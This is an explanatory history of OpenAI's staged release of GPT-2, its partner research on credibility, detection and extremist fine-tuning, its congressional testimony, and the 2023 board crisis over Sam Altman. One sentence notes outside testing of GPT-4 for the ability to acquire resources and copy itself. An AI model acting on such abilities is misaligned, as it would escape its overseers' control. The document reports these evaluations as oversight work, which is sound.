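OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its May update, which also set out the plan to publish larger versions in turn. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Solaiman and colleagues present the February release as the first stage. Their account is neater than the one OpenAI gave in February, when it had not committed to releasing the larger versions. OpenAI did keep its promise of a public review after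 six months.

OpenAI's reasons for each step also changed. In May, it argued that many others could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version. By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, so holding it back could hardly protect anyone. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models and said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process".

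### What the delay produced

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremist use of the model, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research. They had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's legal liability but not the partner's.

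The outside research that informed OpenAI's decisions came from people who needed OpenAI's permission to publish. The terms may have discouraged some groups, but they didn't prevent the publication of unwelcome results, as the Middlebury work shows.

*The Cornell tests.* In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a disinformation operation, a person generated many samples and chose which to show. The experiment therefore measured the quality of GPT-2's best output and is weak evidence about its typical output. Solaiman and colleagues report different figures for hand-picked samples, about 66% for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger ones.

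The researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, then tested stories that had not been hand-picked. For each of the three larger models, they took 300 stories, cleaned them with a program, and showed one story to each of 200 online respondents. Respondents rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many respondents complained that their story was incoherent, and some suspected fake news, but none mentioned that a machine might have written it. The models generated every story from the first sentence of the same Times article, about a North Korean cargo ship, so the scores may not hold for other subjects.

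OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two models as a reason to release the full model. That was sensible for that one step, but the larger jump was from 355 million to 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had released the 774-million version in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up the test. Staged release has a general weakness. If a company compares each model only with the one before, every step can look small, and the company may never have to ask whether the total is too large.

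*Detection.* A platform that wants to filter out machine-written text needs a program that recognises it. In August, OpenAI put existing methods in the "low to mid-90s" for accuracy and estimated that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. The difference sounds slight, but most text online was written by people, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a social network screens a million posts, 10,000 of them from a machine, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds (the figures are invented). The detector catches 9,500 machine posts. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts:

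0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500 false alarms

Only 16% of the flagged posts would come from a machine. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 human-written ones, so 91% of its flags would be right.

OpenAI's November detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model. Someone who knew about such tools could evade them more often. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%.

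Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. The four resulting models produced propaganda that largely kept to the ideology of its source, and a public detector missed most of it. This showed that misuse was possible. To find out whether anyone was attempting it, OpenAI's staff looked in online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment.

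Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but no code and only a few explicit plans, and they reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far". The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers believed media attention to the February announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's own publicity had probably caused much of the interest it was monitoring. They acknowledged that watching forums wouldn't reveal every threat, because governments and well-funded criminals don't plan in public. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

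The lack of visible misuse could mean that caution worked or that the danger was small. For unskilled users the second explanation is more likely, because anyone could download a half-size version from August and OpenAI found no serious misuse. OpenAI concluded that these users were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It also expected staged release to affect mainly "the low and middle ends" of the range of malicious actors, so the delay was most effective against the people least prepared to do harm.

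### The replication

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The earlier GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so he calculated that it would need about 80 processors for a month, or ten rented servers at $5,300 each, for a total of roughly $50,000. He doubled that to allow for mistakes and guessed that a copy was at least a couple of months away.

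Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size by June. He intended to publish it, changed his mind after talking with other researchers, and explained why in posts ending with *Addendum* (2019). He said his model was less capable than OpenAI's, but thought releasing it would still undermine his message about caution.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, chose to release their replica of GPT-2. They had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt GPT-2's training text from Reddit links. In August, they and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, along with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that came close to GPT-2 on most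 of their measures. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google had donated the computers.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models generate, so restricting them hurt the people trying to detect it. OpenAI's own detector gives this second argument some support, since OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, a Facebook model. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) credits Gokaslan and Cohen's rebuilt text collection with an important part in RoBERTa's development.

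OpenAI could answer that Leahy's decision and the timing both count in its favour. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet none had published a full-size copy. Gokaslan and Cohen's release came about six months after the announcement, so the delay gave OpenAI more breathing room than Howard had expected.

### What reporters wrote and what researchers thought

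OpenAI briefed selected journalists under embargo, so their stories appeared together on 14 February. The Next Web criticised OpenAI for combining news about one model with a discussion of whether to release powerful models in general, and headline writers for merging the two into a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". OpenAI had not claimed that. Its staff said they were unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous and were mainly worried about text generators as a class.

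The "too dangerous" claim kept circulating after the correction. When OpenAI released the full model in November, the technology site Slashdot ran a story from The Verge under the title *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*. Reporters were now attributing to OpenAI a claim it had not made. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about AI for general readers, called the original headline "overwrought" but still found GPT-2's text astonishingly humanlike.

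Researchers who worked on language were much more critical. On 15 February, one day after the announcement, Howard described the academic reaction as largely negative. Many academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the fullest version of that case. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019), he called the work good but mainstream, a step that any of dozens of laboratories might take within a month or two. He argued that withholding it made sense only if OpenAI's technology was different from everyone else's. He thought OpenAI's staff might well be sincerely worried, but also that they had a habit of using their blog to win press coverage for immature work, often by playing up its safety side. Anima Anandkumar, another prominent researcher, was harsher, accusing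 OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

Some of the anger was about access. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. This complaint is stronger than the charge of hype, because OpenAI had justified the delay as giving experts time to study the risks. OpenAI later addressed it in part through research partnerships with four institutions.

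Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, objected on principle in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, which society has to restrict, from deceptive ones, such as photo-editing software. He argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so secrecy makes them more dangerous. He also wrote that people would believe OpenAI's results without checking them because of its earlier open-source work, and that it was now relying on trust it had earned by behaving differently. He suggested that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date.

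Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted the comparison with Photoshop, because people communicate mainly in words and can't treat all of them as suspect. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Campaigns that once needed many paid writers or obvious copy-and-paste could now produce endless varied comments cheaply. Zelikman conceded that someone would probably reproduce GPT-2 within months and that governments and large companies could do so at any time. He defended the delay mostly as low-stakes practice, since researchers and lawmakers would need rules before the stakes rose.

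Howard sympathized with the caution but wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. Researchers who find a computer security flaw normally warn those at risk before publishing the details, and he did not want AI to adopt a weaker rule. But the people most likely to run a damaging disinformation campaign could afford $100,000, while most of those who might defend against one could not.

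These writers agreed on more than their tone suggests. Lipton and Zhang both accepted that realistic fake text posed a risk, and Zelikman accepted that the delay would be short. They disagreed about whether a few months had any value, which depends on how people use the time. OpenAI's partners used it to produce measurements that nobody had in February, but the new laws Zelikman hoped for would have taken far longer than nine months.

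### What OpenAI earned, and who copied it

People who worked on rules for AI gave OpenAI the most credit. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review in August that the staged release was "a useful experiment" that had exposed many subtle problems. He was not a neutral observer, since OpenAI was a member of the partnership and was working with it on publication rules. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, had less reason to favor OpenAI. She thought the delay had done little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but she expected people running later projects to see staged release as an option. Congress also heard testimony from OpenAI on synthetic media in June.

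Reporters and their readers believed that OpenAI had built something powerful and had responsibly withheld it. That was partly mistaken, but it helped OpenAI's safety reputation. Language researchers did not share this belief, and some trusted OpenAI less than before. In February, *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) introduced OpenAI as a non-profit research group. By August, with the capped-profit company in place, MIT Technology Review called it a for-profit, which made it easier to suspect a marketing stunt.

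The February announcement was weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. Withholding GPT-2 lost the company goodwill among researchers but brought it worldwide coverage, so a laboratory that cared only about publicity might have done the same. The following nine months are better evidence. OpenAI's staff monitored forums, negotiated agreements, published findings that made their own model look dangerous, and finally released the full model. The release itself is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger models were already public and OpenAI had little left to protect.

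Other laboratories copied parts of the approach during 2019:

- The Allen Institute and the University of Washington at first held back the large versions of Grover and shared them early with other researchers. Their chief executive at the Allen Institute, Oren Etzioni, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Grover team also argued that releasing large generators helps defenders.
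- Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration but kept back its large GPT-2-based model.
- AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version of its text generator equal in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.
- Salesforce, the business-software company, published its model, CTRL, with an analysis of the social effects of such systems.

Only Grover's release followed something close to the full procedure. AI21 released a model the same size as one that was already public, and Salesforce adopted the analysis without the delay. Most of the evidence for OpenAI's influence comes from OpenAI, though Etzioni's remarks confirm that influence in Grover's case. OpenAI seems to have made it normal, for a while, for laboratories to explain their release decisions, but it did not establish a rule that they should wait.

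### GPT-2 as a precedent

The delay has become easier to criticize over time. Gokaslan and Cohen's text collection was the most downloaded on Hugging Face's site in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February, and Gokaslan attributes its importance to OpenAI's refusal to publish the original. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed that anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) noted. OpenAI had released that version on the first day, but the low price still makes the alarm of 2019 look dated.

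GPT-2 is a natural comparison for anyone who suspects a stunt when a company withholds a model. The comparison is good only if the new model is as easy to copy. Two graduates could match GPT-2 within months because its method was public and $50,000 of computing was enough. If only a few companies can afford to build a model, withholding it delays others for longer. Critics then can't rely on a replication to expose an exaggerated claim, so they have to ask for evidence of the danger. In February 2019, OpenAI had little such evidence beyond samples it had chosen itself.

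Jack Clark, who defended the decision in 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, drew a related lesson five years later, after co-founding Anthropic. In a passage that Willison quotes, he calls it "a big problem" to take imagined future risks and "use them to justify policy actions in the present". He adds that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, so people should be very careful about granting any. He still stands by one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

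## How lawmakers and reporters treated OpenAI before the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's staff testified to Congress before GPT-2 existed. In November 2016, Greg Brockman appeared before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz. *Statement of Greg Brockman* called the hearing an "important first opportunity" for senators to understand AI. In April 2018, the month OpenAI published its Charter, Jack Clark appeared before a House Oversight subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) focused on ethics, jobs, and the need to measure and forecast progress in AI.

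Two months later Brockman introduced OpenAI to the House Science Committee as "a non-profit artificial intelligence development organization" with three arms, for capabilities, safety and policy (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). The description was accurate, though by their own later account OpenAI's leaders had already decided to create the for-profit entity they announced nearly nine months after the hearing. The reporter for IPWatchdog (2018), a patent-law publication, pointed out that the witnesses had ties to Google and Elon Musk that were "not readily apparent".

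OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company by the time of the committee's hearing on 26 June 2019. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, now called OpenAI "an artificial intelligence research and development company", so OpenAI did not hide the change from Congress. The committee also invited two critics of the industry, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. According to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, the discussion was about bias, work and the economy.

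Before the 2023 board crisis, legislators considered OpenAI credible enough to explain a technology that few of them understood. But inviting its staff to testify alongside the company's critics doesn't show that legislators deferred to OpenAI by accepting claims they could have checked.

### The essay of February 2023

OpenAI made its fullest bid for trust on 24 February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". As reasons to believe the promise, it cited the Charter's stop-and-assist clause and its own corporate structure. It said that its cap on returns removed any incentive to pursue profit without limit and release something catastrophically dangerous. It also said that the nonprofit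 governing the company could override any for-profit interest, and could even cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it.

Readers could not check the first two of these reasons. If Dario Amodei's account of the 2019 deal is right, Microsoft had a veto over mergers that no outsider knew about. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the cap, and its plan to raise the cap every year became public only in November 2023. The nonprofit's authority was the best of the three reasons, because it rested on law and the board used it nine months later.

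The essay also took a new position on releasing models. In 2019 OpenAI had held back GPT-2 to give people time to prepare. In 2023 it argued for releasing successively stronger systems early, because "a gradual transition" would let institutions adapt while the stakes were low. Both arguments appeal to safety, and the second is strong, since nobody can write sensible rules for a system they have never seen. Early release also served OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would decide when that had happened.

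### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman first testified to Congress before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of current AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), covers almost three hours of discussion.

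In his opening statement Altman called OpenAI "an unusual company", said "We are governed by a nonprofit", and cited the Charter. He asked the government to intervene, perhaps by requiring a licence to develop and release models above some level of capability. The senators were impressed. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies that would "come before us and plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal closed by saying that many industries tell Congress they favour rules and then object to every actual rule, but that he sensed a willingness from these witnesses that was "genuine and authentic".

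John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy then asked him: "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" Altman drew laughter by replying that he loved his current job, and he offered to send names of qualified people. Kennedy may have been half joking when he asked the head of a company about running its regulator, but he accepted Altman's offer to suggest other candidates.

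Cory Booker, a Democrat, was the only senator who raised OpenAI's structure. He called Altman "a bit of a unicorn", asked "Could you explain, why nonprofit?", and added that OpenAI had "even capped the VC people" (its venture-capital investors). Altman began with the company's founding and the wish to build AGI with humanity's interests at heart. He had not reached the cap when Booker interrupted ("I think that's all good") and moved on to advertising. Senators had seven minutes each, which partly explains why Booker moved on so quickly. But his question invited Altman to praise OpenAI, and he never came back to how high the cap was or what the nonprofit could do.

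Later in the hearing, Booker described his worries about corporate intentions and told Altman that he found Altman's values compelling and believed in them "from our conversations". "But absent that", he said, he wanted to explore what happens when companies that already control so much of people's lives dominate AI. He had excluded OpenAI from the companies that worried him on the basis of private conversations with its chief executive. Blumenthal also said he had talked to Altman privately and was sure that Altman cared "deeply and intensely".

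Most of the coverage was about Altman's request for regulation. Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) carried the headline "Regulate me", and GeekWire's reporter (2023) found him "a marked contrast from tech leaders of the past". The GeekWire story began with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, though, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by pointing to the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI.

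### The sceptics in the room

Marcus, sitting next to Altman, argued against relying on OpenAI's mission. "Missions drift," he told the senators. He read out OpenAI's founding aim and said that seven years later the company was "largely beholden to Microsoft". He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, and warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that only big companies can afford keep small ones out. He found Altman's sincerity about his fears "very apparent", but thought the arrangement was fragile because "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". No senator asked Altman to reply to the charge about Microsoft.

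The sceptical senators focused on products and liability. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, doubted that a new agency would avoid regulatory capture and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" When Altman said he saw no reason yet to stop training new models, Hawley asked him whether he was comfortable with everything they had discussed that day. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, pressed him on how OpenAI would pay songwriters whose work it had used, and cut him off when he answered in general terms. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, warned that senators would "look very harshly" on technology that harmed children.

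Nobody asked who sat on the nonprofit's board, what Microsoft's contract allowed it to block, or what would oblige OpenAI under its Charter to stop competing. Nobody also questioned Altman's statement that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". In February the company had written only that efforts like its own ought to submit to such audits, and that it would give details later in the year. The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, had tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to acquire resources and copy itself. Whether that amounted to an audit depends on what the group could see and whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

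Four senators sent Altman further questions in writing. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 22 June to questions on legislation, testing, copyright, children and liability. The nonprofit, the profit cap, the board and his finances did not come up. Kennedy asked for "a specific list of tests" that a model must pass before release. Altman instead described a process in which an internal safety board reviews models much more capable than earlier ones. He said OpenAI "sometimes" sets numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse, but he gave no figures. He listed outside experts among OpenAI's methods but did not repeat the claim about independent audits. He gave the same five-paragraph answer to Kennedy's question about the most important factors in a law and Durbin's question about which safeguards he supported.

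### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No," Altman said. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Without shares, Altman seemed to have no financial reason to cut corners. People later quoted this exchange against him more than any other.

Three years later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman confirmed under questioning that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers responded with a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

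The accusation that Altman hid a stake in OpenAI is weak. His answer to the senators was true of shares in his own name but left out his indirect interest. A newspaper profile from the week of the hearing, which Today in the Markets reposted, mentioned both the answer and the indirect interest, so any senator's aide could have learned of the interest within days.

His other investments matter more. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* describes a trial document listing his holdings, as of the end of 2025, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-power company. Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. That was about half a year before he told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. He might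 therefore have been able to profit from OpenAI's decisions without owning any of it. Kennedy didn't ask about this, and Altman didn't mention it. By Altman's account, he recused himself "on both sides" of the companies' 2024 agreement. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his outside interests.

In May 2026 a group of Republican attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to look into these conflicts. They argued on behalf of future shareholders that Altman's interests have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's financial performance because he holds no direct equity, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. His lack of equity had impressed senators at a 2023 hearing.

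### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to guard the weights of unreleased models, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. The commitments carried no penalty of their own and gave officials no right to inspect anything.

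In written answers to the Senate a month earlier, Altman had said he saw "a role" for voluntary commitments. He named testing before deployment, content provenance, and trust and safety, which overlap heavily with the final text. When the government accepts what a company has already offered, the resulting commitment is weak evidence of the company's sincerity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although they are the ones that operate on the most capable systems. Rost notes that the ratings are one analyst's judgment, but few people would dispute the low rating for voluntary commitments.

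The commitments are poor evidence of special deference to OpenAI. Meta, which had no comparable reputation for caution, signed on the same terms.

### What was already public

A senator who wanted a less flattering picture of OpenAI could have assembled one by June 2023 from published material.

In February 2020 MIT Technology Review published a profile of OpenAI by Karen Hao, who had spent three days at its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people. She wrote that competitiveness and the need for money were eroding the company's founding ideals of openness and collaboration, and that staff guarded their work and the company's public image. OpenAI had warned in its Charter that it would publish less, which partly answered the criticism. The profile circulated widely among AI researchers and technology reporters, and Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open, but nobody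 mentioned it at the Senate hearing three years later.

In December 2020, OpenAI announced the departures that led to Anthropic. Amodei was leaving with a handful of colleagues, and OpenAI wrote that they planned a project with less emphasis on products and more on research. Clark, who had spoken for OpenAI before both House committees, was among those who left. People with inside knowledge had given up well-paid jobs at a leading laboratory, which is a more credible signal than any blog post. But the signal was ambiguous, because founding a rival can pay very well, and at first the founders said little in public about their disagreements with OpenAI. Reporters mostly covered Anthropic as a new start-up with $124 million to spend. At the hearing, Booker named it once, as a company that Google backed, in a question about market concentration, and nobody asked why its founders had left OpenAI,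 whose mission he admired.

Criticism of GPT-4's secrecy spread furthest. In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data, and the hardware and computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. It had disclosed GPT-2's size even while holding back the model, but it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing its size. Researchers objected loudly, though OpenAI did publish a separate System Card on the dangers it had looked for in GPT-4, and Altman sent the Senate a copy. Marcus raised the complaint about training data at the hearing, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, asked in writing what records OpenAI kept. Altman named public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, along with licensed material and data from human trainers. The senators treated this mainly as a matter of copyright and bias, and only Marcus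 connected it with a change in OpenAI's character.

On 20 June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. Five weeks earlier, Blumenthal had described industries that welcome regulation in general but resist each specific rule. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be classified as inherently high-risk, which would bring heavy legal duties. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way. OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's aims.

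The lobbying was compatible with the testimony. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. He consistently asked for strict rules on future systems and light ones on the systems OpenAI was already selling, a position that could reflect sincere concern, shrewd lobbying or both. Other technology reporters picked up TIME's story, but it had no visible effect in Washington, where OpenAI joined the White House commitments a month later.

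### Courtesy or deference?

Much of what the senators said can be explained more simply by Senate courtesy than by OpenAI's reputation. At the same hearing, Ossoff called Booker "brilliant and handsome," and Booker returned the compliment. Blumenthal thanked IBM along with OpenAI, and Durbin's remark about companies pleading for regulation covered both companies.

Altman also helped Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator who wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, by agreeing with him at every step. IBM's Montgomery was just as courteous, but she didn't think a new agency was needed, and Graham interrupted her repeatedly and told her he couldn't understand her answer. Graham rewarded agreement. If the senators had been responding to reputations for responsibility, IBM, which had a standing ethics board, might have expected gentler treatment.

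OpenAI's usefulness to the senators does not explain why Booker cited its form and its leader's values in setting it apart from other companies. Nor does it explain why the senators tested the company's structure less than any other part of Altman's testimony, though he had offered it in his first minute as a reason for trust. They could have asked about the board or the profit cap without losing a witness. The evidence that they deferred to OpenAI is therefore fairly strong on its governance and weak on its products, which Blackburn, Hawley and Ossoff questioned sharply. This deference did not bring OpenAI any law it had asked for, since Congress never created the agency.

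In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman with questions about safety and quoted his 2023 testimony back to him. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee, where he argued against rules that might slow American companies down. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this "a notable shift in posture". The reporter for Fortune (2025) still found the lawmakers "largely friendly and deferential". The board crisis and the resignations of 2024 were public by then, so a reputation for safety can hardly explain the welcome. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because the committee was different and its subject was competition with China. No senator had questioned Altman in 2023 about OpenAI's reorganisation or about honouring the Charter, but Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated,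 did so in 2025, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025).

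## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

Six months after Altman told the Senate "We are governed by a nonprofit", the nonprofit's board dismissed him. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. These events were the hardest test of the board's authority, which OpenAI had long offered as a reason to trust the company.

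### How the board got its majority

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, which reduced the board to six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The departures had lowered that majority from five votes to four, which Sutskever and the three outside directors could supply together.

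Sutskever described the preparations under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A forum user posted the public excerpts as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he raised his concerns with the three outsiders, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

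Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The group was fragile. That October, after Toner co-wrote a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, he had told Altman, at least at one point, that he supported removing her from the board.

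### Five days

**Friday 17 November.** Around noon in San Francisco, Altman joined a video call and learned that the board had fired him. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023), the board wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered its work. It invoked the mission and the Charter but gave no example of his lack of candour, and it did not connect the decision to any danger from OpenAI's models. It named Murati interim chief executive and expected a "seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chair of the board but announced that he would keep his job at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned too. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, reportedly learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. Its shares fell by nearly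 3%.

On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted after a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Investors including Microsoft, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive Capital began pressing for Altman's return. Thrive was about to lead a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, in which employees expected to sell some of their own shares. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a settlement.

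On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati was trying to reinstate them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear said that before taking the job he had checked that the board hadn't removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Overnight, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

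On Monday 20 November, employees threatened in an open letter to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%, signed it. Microsoft offered to match their pay. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's shares rose to a record that day.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive. The new interim board would be Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only existing director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

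### Why legal control was not enough

The directors kept their legal authority throughout. When Sutskever changed sides on Monday, the board had four members, so the three outsiders still formed a majority. On the night they gave in, they could have dismissed Shear, appointed someone else or refused to sign anything.

But while the board could choose who ran OpenAI, it could not make anyone work there. The company's value lay in its researchers and the computing power Microsoft supplied. A researcher who quit alone would have given up a lot, since the employee share sale was close and a new employer might not have had comparable computers or colleagues. Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss by letting staff move together, at the same pay, to a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology.

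Employees risked even less by signing the letter, because they were only threatening to resign. If the board gave in, they would keep their jobs and probably the share sale, and if it didn't, they had Microsoft's offer. Even employees who thought the directors had a point had reasons to sign, and refusing became more awkward as more colleagues signed. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. The 97% signing rate is therefore poor evidence of what staff thought of the board's reasons, though it is good evidence that the board was weak. Nobody found out how many employees would have gone to Microsoft, and the directors could have found out only by risking the company.

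According to Sutskever, executives told the board at a meeting after Altman's dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with it. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at the time was "definitely" no.

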